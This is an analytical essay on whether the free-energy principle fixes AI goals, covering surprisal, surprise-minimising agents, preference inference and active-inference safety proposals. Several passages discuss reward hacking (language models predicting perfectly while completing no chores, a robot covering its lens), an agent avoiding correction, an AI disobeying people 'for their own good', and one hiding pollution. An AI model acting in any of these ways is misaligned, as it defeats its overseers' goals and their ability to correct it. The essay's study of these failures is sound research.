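The debate has used "surprise" for three different things. Felt surprise is a psychological reaction. Surprisal under a predictive model is −ln q(x), where q is what the agent expects to happen. Surprisal under prior preferences is −ln p*(x), where p* is high for whatever the agent wants. In the 2012 dialogue, Clark separates felt surprise from surprisal with the example of someone who sees a pink elephant in the room. The elephant may be the brain's best explanation of its data and still astonish the person who sees it.

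The probabilities that represent an agent's preferences can differ widely from the actual chances of events. Suppose a commuter's train is late nine days in ten, but a late train has a probability of 0.01 in her preferences. Her lottery ticket has one chance in 14 million of winning, but winning has a probability of 0.9 in her preferences.

| Event | Felt surprise | Surprisal under her predictive model | Surprisal under her prior preferences |
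|---|---|---|---|
| The train is late | none | 0.1 nats | 4.6 nats |
| The ticket wins | great | 16.5 nats | 0.1 nats |

The dark-room argument uses "surprise" in both of the senses in the last two columns. "Living things keep surprise low" is plausible if it means that they stay in the states they need or want to be in. "A dark room holds no surprises" is true of a predictive model that has adapted to the dark. Because the two claims use different senses of the word, together they imply nothing about living things and dark rooms.

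The argument about AI contains the same switch in the other direction. Its first premise is defensible only if surprisal is measured against prior preferences, but its conclusion is about a predictable world. An AI whose preferences assigned a high probability to carnivals would keep its surprisal low by holding carnivals, even if it could predict almost nothing about them.

### Why a paperclip maximiser also minimises surprise

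Surprisal under prior preferences places no limit on what an agent can want. Take any utility function u over finitely many outcomes, and define

p*(x) = exp(u(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(u(x)) over all the outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

−ln p*(x) = ln Z − u(x).

Since ln Z is the same for every outcome, the policy with the highest expected utility is also the policy with the lowest expected surprisal. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes this point in his essay *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. Surprisal is also the length of the best code for an outcome, so a utility maximiser acts to make the world cheap to describe under one particular model. (The number of outcomes has to be finite because, if utility rises without limit over infinitely many outcomes, Z can be infinite and the probabilities don't exist.)

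Suppose that an AI can make zero, one or two paperclips, and that its utility is the number of clips.

| Paperclips | Utility | Probability under p* | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 2.41 nats |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.41 nats |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 nats |

Each extra paperclip reduces surprise by exactly one nat. For an AI that hated paperclips, the same construction would reverse the probabilities, and an empty box would be the least surprising outcome. Both machines minimise surprise, so knowing that a machine does this isn't enough to tell whether it favours paperclips or hates them.

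In active inference, risk is the expected surprisal minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so for a given expected surprisal, more varied outcomes carry less risk. If the paperclip AI could choose any mixture of outcomes, it would minimise its risk by matching p* and making two clips only 67 per cent of the time. Multiplying the utilities by ten before building p* raises that figure above 99.9 per cent.

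### Setting the preferences by hand

Torresan and colleagues tested how much the choice of preferences matters. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid, had to learn what their actions did, and had four moves to reach the bottom right corner. Of the 256 possible policies, six reached it. The agents all used the same free-energy method and differed only in p*. "Hard" preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, and "soft" ones spread it over squares near the goal. Some agents also had a separate target for each step, which marked out a route, while others had only the final goal. Each kind had ten agents, and each agent had 200 attempts.

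With a marked route and hard preferences, every agent reached the goal on every attempt from the eighth onwards. With the route but soft preferences, agents took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. Without a route, the success rate dropped sharply at around the fiftieth attempt, and after that at least 60 per cent of the agents succeeded on most attempts. But these agents learned more about the grid and found all six ways to the goal, which might help them if one became blocked.

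The formula also had the odd side effect that agents without a route sometimes rated policies highly because they had hardly tried them. Suppose that p* assigns a probability of 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. A policy that the agent knows will end on a wrong square has a risk of 4.6 nats. If the agent knows nothing about a policy, so that all nine squares seem equally likely, the risk is only 1.9 nats. Torresan and colleagues see this effect as a hidden incentive to explore.

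The paper concludes that goals do not emerge from minimising free energy alone, and that specifying p* amounts to designing a reward function. This conclusion follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on the size of the grid, which is tiny. A person or a process such as evolution has to supply the preferences.

### Agents that avoid surprise for its own sake

A designer can also leave preferences out and reward an agent for meeting familiar situations. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, did this with a method whose name stands for surprise-minimising reinforcement learning. At each step the agent fits a simple model to the states it has seen so far in the current episode, and its reward for reaching a new state is

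r = log p(s),

the negative of the state's surprisal under that model. Here surprisal really does depend on a predictive model that learns from experience, which is the kind that should lead to the dark room.

Minimising surprise led to nearly perfect play in Tetris. Blocks keep falling whatever the player does, so a player who does nothing soon faces one unfamiliar heap after another. Clearing rows keeps the board low and familiar. After training, the agent played without dying, about as well as one that Berseth and colleagues rewarded directly for staying alive. Agents rewarded for novelty got worse over time because they built increasingly varied heaps. In the shooting game Doom, the surprise minimiser learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, and another learned to keep its footing on a pedestal while objects hit it.

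In a haunted-house environment, enemies chased the agent, and the doors to a safe room moved between episodes. With an added bonus for exploring, the agent learned to search for the doors, even though this raised its surprise at first before greatly lowering it. Without the bonus, it didn't explore enough to reach the room.

Berseth and colleagues chose these unstable settings because they produce novelty by themselves. They expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games, where little happens until the player acts. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested this contrast in two simple worlds. In one, butterflies moved at random, and the surprise minimiser caught them because a caught butterfly no longer moves. The other was a maze where nothing moved except the agent, and there the surprise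 minimiser stood still. A surprise maximiser found the way out of the maze and avoided the butterflies. On the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a road, the surprise minimiser scored zero. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) describes the same inactivity in the maze.

Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that seeks or avoids surprise, choosing whichever changes the entropy of its experience more, compared with acting at random. It escaped the maze and survived at Tetris. On a large map, it caught more than half of the butterflies. On a small map, where even random wandering caught most of them, catching and avoiding butterflies changed the entropy by about the same amount, and the agent settled on avoiding them. Seeking surprise, avoiding it, or choosing between the two did not amount to a preference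 for catching butterflies.

Language models have since behaved like the agent in the dark room. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained models of three sizes, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to do household chores in a text simulation, and added a small reward for getting better at predicting their next observation. At all three sizes, the models ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing no chores. They used all 50 steps of each episode in situations they could predict.

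The prediction reward caused this only in combination with the way the training algorithm scales scores. A finished chore earned 10 points, and the prediction reward could add at most 0.1 over a whole episode. But the algorithm compares a group of attempts by subtracting their average score and dividing by their standard deviation. When every attempt at a chore fails, their scores differ almost entirely because of the prediction rewards, and the division magnifies those differences. If half the attempts score 0 and half score 0.02, the scores become −1 and +1, just as they would if the higher score were 0.2. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller therefore didn't help. When Wang removed the division, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 51.6 per cent of its chores, about the same as the 49.5 per cent it completed with no prediction reward. Random rewards of the same size, which the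 model couldn't influence, cut success to 23.4 per cent but never trapped it.

### The charge of emptiness

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, gives a blunter version of Sun and Firestone's worry that the theory could explain anything. He calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology, and says that its supporters, including Friston, widely agree. Byrnes accepts that tautologies can be very useful, since every theorem is one, including Noether's theorem, which derives a conservation law from each symmetry in the laws of physics. But he has yet to see a claim about how the brain works that is easier to discuss with the free-energy principle than without it.

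A follower of Friston can say that a thermostat "predicts" a steady temperature and switches on the heater to make the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the thermostat's spring is sticky, or if two thermostats must both switch on before the heater runs. Anyone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback device can work out the answers, and he doubts that talk of prediction would help. He also thinks that the brain must learn to predict in a different way from how it learns to act. After a wrong prediction, the brain can observe what happened instead, but after a bad action, it can't observe which action would have been best. In 2024 he added that people can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it.

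Byrnes has a good test of whether a claim follows from the free-energy principle, which is to look for a case that satisfies the principle but not the claim. A simple organism in perfectly uniform surroundings has no need to learn anything, yet it satisfies the principle as well as any other organism does. The principle therefore can't imply that living things learn about their environments, although many do. The paperclip maximiser and the paperclip hater are the same kind of counterexample for claims about goals.

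Defenders of the free-energy principle mostly accept that it is a tautology but deny that this matters. In the comments under *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, one compares it to Hamiltonian mechanics, a general way of writing the laws of motion that applies to both atoms and stars but gives little information about either until someone fills in the details. Byrnes answers that physicists who tried to avoid Hamiltonian mechanics would keep running into it, whereas he has never run into free energy. Another defender sees the principle as an attempt to define "agent" and "belief" in physical terms, which might expose a contradiction in everyday ideas about minds, just as efforts to make mathematics exact exposed one in the seemingly obvious idea that every property defines a set. A third distinguishes the principle from active inference, which makes claims about how agents choose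 that could turn out to be wrong. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* compares active inference to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although it fails as a general theory.

The defenders are right that a principle can organise models without predicting anything itself. Physicists write very different theories in Hamiltonian form, and when one of them fails, that doesn't count against the form. But a principle of this kind can't serve as a premise about what an AI will want, because it is compatible with anything the AI might want. The philosopher Colin Klein also argues, by analogy with grammar, that a theory of the mind can fit all the behaviour and still be wrong. Several theories of syntax may allow exactly the same sentences, and some of them are still wrong about how speakers produce them.

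By contrast, the claim that a particular machine minimises a fixed measure of surprise can be false. Suppose a company trains a home robot whose only reward is for low surprisal in its camera images. It might learn to put toys away and shut doors in a house full of small children, but it would probably stand still in an empty one. If it could reach its lens, covering it would be easier than tidying, but this would work less well if the reward also counted sound from a microphone. Berseth and colleagues point out that adding or removing a sense changes what a surprise minimiser does. These predictions depend on the robot's reward, senses, training and surroundings, and engineers could test each of them.

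## The argument that shared models of the world bring shared goals

If the free-energy principle is compatible with any goal, an AI's goals have to come from somewhere else. Some followers of active inference hope that they could come from people and AIs learning to see the world in the same way. Roman Leventov, an independent researcher who writes about active inference and AI alignment, made this case in a 2023 post, *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*. His argument runs as follows:

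- An active-inference agent chooses its plans with its generative model, the probabilities that it gives to observations and their hidden causes.
- If people and AIs shared a generative model, they would arrive at the same predictions and plans.
- So agreement on goals "will take care of itself".

Leventov divides a generative model into fact, science and methodology. Fact covers the present state of the world, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and science covers how the world changes. Methodology covers epistemology, rationality, logic and ethical deliberation. He considers methodology the most important part, because people who share methods can settle the science, and then the facts.

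His example is an instruction to make people happy. An AI that received it would need a view on what happiness is, how to check for it, and whether it matters if other creatures suffer along the way. He says the instruction has almost no chance of success unless the AI's views match ours. This has some merit, since a doctor in 1750 who sincerely wanted his patient to recover might still have bled her. But the example only supports the claim that shared beliefs are necessary for good results, and the argument works only if they are also sufficient.

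### Belief sharing and curiosity

In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) make the similar-sounding claim that "shared goals emerge from shared narratives", and that shared generative models provide the narratives. They illustrate belief sharing with an elephant in a dark room. One person would have to feel the tail, the legs and the trunk in turn to work out what was there. Six people who called out what they felt would work it out sooner, provided they all knew what a trunk was. They also consider curiosity essential to intelligence, and expect a truly intelligent AI to start asking people questions.

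This is a weaker claim than Leventov's. Friston and colleagues count prior preferences as part of the generative model, so agents that share the whole model also share the preferences. They don't argue that agreeing on the facts is enough to produce shared goals. They also warn against undesirable equilibria, including some that resemble the relationship between predators and prey. Curiosity doesn't rule those out, because a leopard hunts better if it learns where antelope drink.

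### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each cover a coin with a hand. If both coins show the same face, Anna keeps both coins, and otherwise Ben does. They agree on the rules and on the 50 per cent chance of a match, and each knows what the other wants. They lift their hands and see two heads. Anna is pleased and Ben is not, although they have no facts left to dispute.

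In active inference terms, Anna and Ben have the same predictions, q, but different prior preferences, p*. If a match has probability 0.9 in Anna's preferences and 0.1 in Ben's, then two heads, which is a match, has a surprisal of 0.1 nats under her preferences and 2.3 nats under his.

The argument depends on what "model" means. If a model contains only facts and scientific laws, matching pennies is a counterexample to the second step. If it also contains prior preferences, the second step is close to true by definition, but then the argument assumes the agreement about what to want that it was supposed to explain. Evidence that agents can pool their observations, as in the elephant example, supports sharing only in the first sense, so using it to support agreement on goals would equivocate on "model".

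Even agents with identical preferences may conflict. A reader of Leventov's post imagined copying an agent and putting both copies in a place with only enough resources for one, where they would have to compete. Leventov replied that this was a valid caveat and that the post should have taken more account of game theory. Each copy wants "me" to survive, but "me" refers to a different agent for each copy. Anna and Ben could likewise both have the preference "I win". Friston and colleagues describe preferences in this self-centred way, as how likely it is that "this would happen to me". Agents with shared preferences will agree only if the preferences are about the same outcome, such as Anna winning or the players splitting the money.

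### The reply from shared ethics

Leventov can give a better reply, because his methodology includes ethics. If Anna and Ben both accept that everyone's interests count equally, neither will mind much who gets the pennies. Shared ethics also narrows more serious disputes. For example, two sisters who agree to divide an inheritance equally may still quarrel over what the house is worth, but a surveyor can settle that.

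However, "everyone's interests count equally" is a value premise, even if it is called a method. A method that assumed less about values would leave more room for disagreement. One example is the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Two people could follow it faithfully and still reach very different conclusions, because they started from different judgements.

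A related essay, *AI alignment as a translation problem*, describes alignment as a repeated exchange in which agents present information to each other, update their models, and check whether they can find plans that both sides "estimate as net positive". This is a sensible description of negotiation, and it doesn't require the two sides to want the same things. But which plans qualify depends on what each side counts as positive. If an AI had little to gain from people, there might be few plans that both sides would accept.

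### Knowing about values and having them

A swindler may know better than a widow's children what she loves and fears, yet care about her values only as a means to her money. In an active-inference agent, information about what people want belongs in the agent's beliefs, q, whereas its preferences, p*, determine what it tries to bring about. An AI could be 99 per cent sure that the people of a town want a clean river while its own preferences concern only a factory's output. Learning more about the townspeople might then only help it hide the factory's pollution from them.

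Qian (2026) argues in *A Mathematical Theory of Value* that the world supplies a target for learning beliefs but not for learning goals. Suppose that one gambler expects a coin to land heads 10 per cent of the time and another expects 90 per cent, each with as much confidence as ten earlier tosses would justify. After they watch 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, their estimates are 49.6 and 50.4 per cent. If one has bet on heads and the other on tails, they still want opposite outcomes even though their beliefs now nearly agree. Qian concludes that control or selection can change a goal, but that an agent can't learn a goal from reality as it learns a belief.

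A moral realist would object that the world does contain facts about what is good. Even if it does, an AI that discovered those facts would still need a disposition to act on them, just as a swindler may know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

Language models have given practical importance to the distinction between knowing what people value and sharing those values. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* holds that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was already good at extracting people's preferences from human data. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant, not just what they literally said. This is good evidence that an AI can learn what people value. GPT-4's helpfulness is also evidence about how it behaves, but OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, and a model trained to write blackmail letters could use the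 same knowledge of human feelings.

### What behaviour leaves open

Perhaps an AI could pick up people's preferences by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a basic obstacle. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores actions by how much the person values them, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The resulting policy, or pattern of behaviour, is

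π = p(R).

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose that Clara eats lunch in a canteen. If the cake is on the counter, she takes cake. If it is in the kitchen and she would have to ask for it, she takes soup. Here are some explanations:

| What Clara values (R) | How she chooses (p) |
|---|---|
| Soup more than cake | takes what she values most, but gives in to any cake she can see |
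| Cake more than soup | takes what she values most, but is too shy to ask for cake |
| Cake more than soup | takes what she values least, but gives in to any cake she can see |
| Whatever she in fact does | takes what she values most |
| The opposite of whatever she does | takes what she values least |
| Nothing | follows a fixed habit |

Every explanation fits what she does at every lunch. A helpful robot would hide the cake if it believed the first explanation and fetch her a slice if it believed the second. Watching more lunches wouldn't show which is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner. They also apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an AI does without knowing the true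 reward function, its loss under some possible reward function will be at least half the worst possible.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Their argument then has four steps:

- Given any planner and reward that fit Clara, a program needs only a little extra code to work out her policy. So her policy can't be much more complex than the simplest explanation of it.
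- A little more code turns the policy into any of the last three rows of the table. For the fourth row, it just gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. These odd explanations are therefore among the simplest.
- A reasonable explanation needs more information, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine.
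- Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs. That turns the first row into the third, so simplicity hardly distinguishes Clara's values from their opposite.

Critics have attacked the third step, which is a conjecture. The odd explanations all contain Clara's policy, and the shortest way to write down that policy might be to write down her real planner and reward. If so, a search for short programs would find the reasonable explanation first. But the shortest program for predicting a human may contain nothing that looks like a planner or a reward, since nobody has shown that brains work that way.

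The fourth step is less exact than it looks. On the usual weighting, each extra binary digit in an explanation's program halves the explanation's probability, so even ten digits for the minus signs would make the reversed version about a thousand times less likely. But a different programming language could favour the reversed version by as much.

Another objection is that a rule that can't distinguish a theory from its double negative would be useless in physics too. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* suggests a reply by distinguishing two reasons for attributing preferences to people. Someone who only wants to predict Clara's lunch can use any row of the table, just as a physicist can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. But an AI meant to satisfy her preferences has to identify the right row.

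Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when a friend is giving in to temptation. Asking Clara what she wants would also help, but only if the observer assumes that her answers are a good guide to her values.

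*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives general guarantees on the error in the inferred rewards if the person is "Boltzmann rational", meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If Clara chose this way and took soup 73 per cent of the time, soup would be worth one unit more to her than cake. If the observer assumes only that her choices do about as well in the long run as the best fixed choice, there is no such general guarantee, because she may never reveal how she ranks the options she avoids. The paper acknowledges that Boltzmann rationality isn't realistic for people, since it requires a perfect estimate of every option's value. Boltzmann rationality also settles the problem of the minus signs only by assuming that people favour high values. If Clara favoured low values in the same way, the same lunches would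 make cake worth one unit more than soup.

### Where three designs get their values

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) nonetheless proposes building safer AI out of active inference, using a hierarchy of agents that are each based on a language model. Each agent would keep its beliefs and preferences in plain English instead of tables of numbers. One such preference is to keep solutions simple while satisfying all the test cases. Higher agents would pass preferences down to lower ones. People would put human values in at the top, in the outermost layer, partly as safety constraints that the system may not change.

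Wen argues that an agent's drive to minimise surprise makes it responsive to correction, but whether it does depends on the agent's preferences. If those preferences gave a low probability to anyone interrupting its work, correction would be surprising, and the agent would have a reason to avoid it. The proposal is entirely conceptual, though Wen suggests testing it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, with added measures of how agents respond to feedback and whether their preferences drift.

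Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, ran an experiment on a simulated road with 24 cars. Twelve were background traffic. The other twelve could drive in an aggressive "Hotshot" style or a "Defensive" one, and some or all of them had a gatekeeper, a program that chose between the styles. Every five steps, the gatekeeper simulated 128 possible ten-step futures and estimated the risk. It then averaged its estimate with its neighbours' and switched the car to Defensive driving if the average was too high.

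Over 1,200 runs of each arrangement, gatekeepers on all twelve cars clearly reduced crashes compared with constant Hotshot driving. In the first half of a run, the cars with gatekeepers crashed about as rarely as constantly Defensive cars and were nearly as fast as the Hotshot cars. Later in the run, they crashed more often than the Defensive cars. With gatekeepers on only four cars, the improvement over Hotshot driving was small but measurable.

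The experiment supports looking ahead before choosing how to drive, but offers little support for free energy in particular. The gatekeepers could see everything in the simulation, so Walters and colleagues dropped the entropy terms from their measure, which left ordinary expected utility with later outcomes discounted. The values came from the researchers, who chose the target speed, the penalty for a collision and the reward for keeping a safe distance. In one respect, the design relies on not sharing a model, because it hides the stakeholders' true preferences from the agent that the gatekeeper supervises so that the agent can't learn to exploit them.

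*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024, revised 2025), by Da Costa, Gavenčiak, Friston and colleagues, comes closest to Leventov's idea. It proposes an AI that infers other agents' models of the world, which in active inference contain those agents' preferences, and then acts to fulfil those preferences. It defines a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that the person's model gives to the data the person receives, and harm as the negative of that, which is a surprisal. If the probabilities were the person's forecasts instead of preferences, a misfortune that the person expected would hardly count as harm.

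Da Costa and colleagues say that understanding others doesn't guarantee benevolence, because a competitor can use the same understanding to manipulate or deceive. They therefore add a value premise, a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human being. They give the AI a preferred distribution over other people's harm, in which low harm is much more probable than high harm. If someone reversed that distribution, the same design would produce an AI that understood people just as well but sought to harm them. When the AI's actions affect several people, the designer also has to decide how to weigh one person's harm against another's, which they call a complex ethical and societal question.

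An AI of this kind might disobey people for their own good, so the paper recommends limiting its power until it understands better than any human what benefits them. The paper reports no experiment on alignment. It points to a related system, AXIOM, that learned arcade games within 10,000 steps. This is evidence about learning models of the world, not about caring for people.

The paper also mentions simulations in which whole populations of agents came to share a generative model, including its preferences. That would be a real mechanism for producing shared goals, and researchers could test it with people and AIs. But convergence might take as long as evolution does, and it doesn't by itself determine whose preferences everyone ends up with, so people might adopt the machines' preferences.

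### Settling facts and inspecting preferences

Sharing a model of the facts is still useful, because many disputes that look like conflicts of values rest on different beliefs. Suppose driving fast gains a car 1 point, and two engineers both set the penalty for a crash at 200 points. One thinks driving fast adds a 1 per cent risk of a crash, an expected penalty of 2 points, so she wants the car to slow down. The other thinks the added risk is 0.1 per cent, an expected penalty of 0.2 points, so he wants it to speed up. Crash records could settle which of them is right about the risk. If they agreed that the risk was 1 per cent but he set the penalty for a crash at 50 points, the expected penalty would be 0.5 points for him and 2 for her. They would still disagree about how the car should drive, and crash records could not show which penalty is right.

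Designs that store beliefs and preferences separately may make it easier to tell whether a dispute with a machine is over beliefs or preferences. Friston and colleagues expect that auditors could query explicit models directly and trace how a system reached its conclusions. Active inference doesn't guarantee this. Wen notes that in complex settings its usual tables of numbers are no easier to read than a neural network's weights. Plain English is easier to read, but the written preference also has to be the one that drives the behaviour, and Wen acknowledges doubts about whether natural language makes a system transparent. Engineers could check by changing one written preference and leaving everything else alone. Suppose an assistant's preferences include asking before it deletes a file. If the engineers remove that sentence and the assistant asks just as often, something else is making it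 ask, and they won't find out what by reading its list of preferences.

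## The argument that only heat-driven hardware can have values

If engineers delete a preference from an assistant's list and its behaviour stays the same, they know that something else drives the behaviour. According to Alex Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, nothing inside a digital computer could count as a preference at all. Kiefer, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia and the AI company VERSES, argues as follows:

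- Living agents maximise entropy under constraints.
- An agent has motives of its own only if the random physical fluctuations inside it carry out its thinking.
- Digital computers suppress those fluctuations.
- So agents simulated on digital computers have no motives of their own. This makes them prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways their designers didn't want.

"Deep" alignment is alignment with a machine that "values anything at all", rather than one that only behaves as if it does. According to the last part of the paper, an agent of the right physical kind already has the core of moral agency.

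### Entropy under constraints

Kiefer introduces the first premise with the example of a fire. Whoever builds the fire supplies a spark, dry wood and a gap for air, after which it keeps itself going. The wood and the gap are constraints, which shape the flow of energy without causing it. In Kiefer's view, genes and networks of neurons play the same role in an animal, so life is a kind of "higher-order fire".

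The formal version of the argument starts from the equation for free energy, F = U − TS. If the energy U is fixed, free energy can fall only if the entropy S rises. Kiefer's *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) finds the same pattern in several theories of motivation, including active inference and empowerment, which rewards an agent for influence over what it will observe later. A third theory, maximum occupancy, rewards the agent only for varied actions and outcomes, summed over an endless future. The agent avoids death because it could not act in varied ways afterward.

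The difficulty is that the constraints alone determine an agent's goals. The AI in the discussion of surprise could make zero, one or two paperclips, with preferences of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. This distribution has the highest entropy of any with the same average, 1.58 clips. The AI that dislikes paperclips has the same three numbers in reverse order, and its distribution has the highest entropy for an average of 0.42 clips. Both machines maximise entropy under a constraint, and both distributions have an entropy of 0.83 nats, but their preferences are opposite. Kiefer grants that specific values are constraints, and says that in a living thing they come from its own makeup. Entropy can then explain why an agent is active and varied in what it does, but not which goals it pursues.

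### Mortal and thermodynamic computing

The second premise relies on mortal computation, which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. Ordinary software is immortal, because anyone can copy a program or a network's weights to another machine and get the same results. Hinton imagined hardware whose parts vary in unknown ways, and a learning procedure that exploits those quirks. What such a system learns is useful only on that one device, so the computation "dies with the hardware", as Hinton puts it in a passage quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024).

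In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Anil Seth (2025) recounts in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that some of the evolved circuits depended on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on room temperature, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving the circuits in fridges set to different temperatures.

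The usual argument for mortal computation is that it saves energy. In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) point out that moving data between memory and processor can use nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic itself. A device that computes inside its own memory saves most of that power. Their efficiency argument doesn't depend on whether the device has desires.

Thermodynamic computing is a different idea, though Kiefer treats the two almost as one. Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, describe it as hardware that uses a random process to sample from a distribution of interest. The designer sets the energies of the device's states, and heat moves it randomly between them. Ordinary chips have to overcome this thermal noise. They dissipate between 10,000 and a million kT per simple logic operation, according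 to *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission* (2026), so the third premise is right about them. Researchers have begun to build thermodynamic computers, including the one reported in *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (2026).

A thermodynamic computer need not be mortal, meaning tied to one piece of hardware. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) describes training on a digital computer, after which engineers can put the resulting parameters into hardware. They could in principle put the same parameters into a second device. Thompson's chips were mortal but did not use thermal noise to represent uncertainty. The argument needs the thermodynamic property, because it is about thinking carried out by thermal fluctuations, not about whether anyone can copy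 the result.

### When the two free energies agree

Kiefer's argument uses both thermodynamic and variational free energy, but it doesn't equivocate between them. Kiefer says in a footnote that the two are identical up to units of measurement under a certain form of representation, and refers to an earlier paper for the reasons. This bridge principle can be tested like any other.

The mouse in the hedge provides a test case. It heard a rustle, and its model gave a probability of 0.18 to "cat and rustle" and 0.08 to "wind and rustle". Build a device in which a particle hops between two wells, one standing for the cat and the other for the wind, and set the energy of each well to

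E(s) = −kT ln p(o, s).

That makes 1.71kT for the cat and 2.53kT for the wind. Now make 1,000 copies and start 200 of them in the cat well, to match the mouse's initial belief that a cat is 20 per cent likely. If q(s) is the fraction of copies in each well, the thermodynamic free energy per copy is

U − TS = kT Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)],

which is kT times the variational free energy. It starts at 1.86kT, where the mouse started at 1.86 nats. As heat shakes the particles, they settle into the equilibrium distribution, with about 692 copies in the cat well. The free energy is then 1.35kT, and the device has reached the 69 per cent that Bayes's rule requires without anybody calculating it.

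So the principle is true of this device. John Norton's complaint about Landauer is that people put mere uncertainty into a formula meant for molecules that actually move. That complaint doesn't apply here, because the particles do move and their movement is the uncertainty. But the principle holds only if each physical state occurs with the probability the system assigns to what it represents, and if the energies match the logarithms of the model's probabilities at one particular temperature. If the device is heated from 300 to 600 kelvin, only 60 per cent of the particles end up in the cat well. The device still minimises its thermodynamic free energy, but it no longer follows Bayes's rule for the mouse's model.

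Kiefer (2020), in *Psychophysical identity and free energy*, sets out most of these conditions but does not claim a general proof. He acknowledges that the standard models of the brain in Friston's theory don't meet them, because in those models a neuron's activity represents the mean or spread of a distribution rather than a sample from it. Kiefer therefore treats whether neurons use a sampling code as a key test. Friston made a related distinction in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), assigning thermodynamic free energy to an ensemble of particles and variational free energy to a single particle.

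Ororbia and Friston rely on the weaker claim that the two free energies have the same minima. That doesn't make them identical, since x² and x⁴ are both lowest at zero but differ almost everywhere else. *An introduction to thermodynamic integration and application to dynamic causal models* mentions another common convention, setting kT to 1, which removes joules from the equations. This is convenient for statisticians, but it can't make a laptop's physical energy track the model it runs.

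In a living brain, the identity could account for only a small part of the energy used. A change of belief worth 3 nats, enough to multiply the odds by about 20, corresponds to 3kT, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 watts, which is enough for more than 10²¹ such changes every second. Most of that energy must go to other things, such as pumping ions and keeping cells alive.

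Even where the identity holds, it implies nothing about motives. The two-well device has beliefs of a sort about cats, but it has no stake in whether a cat is there. Rolandi and colleagues work out, in theory, efficient ways to run a thermodynamic computer that inverts matrices. By the standards of Kiefer's paper, such a machine might already be alive on a very small scale. Readers who find this hard to accept have a reason to doubt that the physics is sufficient for motivation.

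### Two robots with the same behaviour

Suppose two robot mice search a building for crumbs. At each junction, each robot draws a random number to decide which way to turn, with odds that depend on where it has found food before. One gets its numbers from thermal noise in a resistor. The other uses a seeded generator, software that turns a starting number into a long sequence with no pattern the robot could detect. If someone records a day's draws from the resistor and plays them to the second robot in an identical building, it makes exactly the same turns as the first.

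The resistor would not be enough for Kiefer. A footnote calls hardware random numbers only "a first step", because in a living thing the variability runs through the whole system. Suppose, then, that the first robot is thermodynamic throughout, with wells and jostling particles in place of every calculation, and the second simulates all of this digitally. The two can still behave alike, and the question is what the first has that the second lacks.

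Unpredictability as such can't be what separates the two robots. Kiefer says it makes little difference whether the unknown causes in a system are truly random or just very complex, since both lie beyond the reach of any reward function. But the seed is also beyond the reach of the second robot's reward function. Someone who knew the seed could predict that robot's every turn, just as someone who knew the position and speed of every molecule could predict the first robot's if physics is deterministic.

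It is also not obvious that noise makes a motive more one's own. If a man who can't decide whether to move to Lisbon tosses a coin and it lands heads, he has not discovered a deeper wish to go. For thermal noise in his neurons to make the motive more his own, it would have to be connected to his concerns in a way the coin isn't. That connection depends on how his brain is organised, which a programmer could try to copy.

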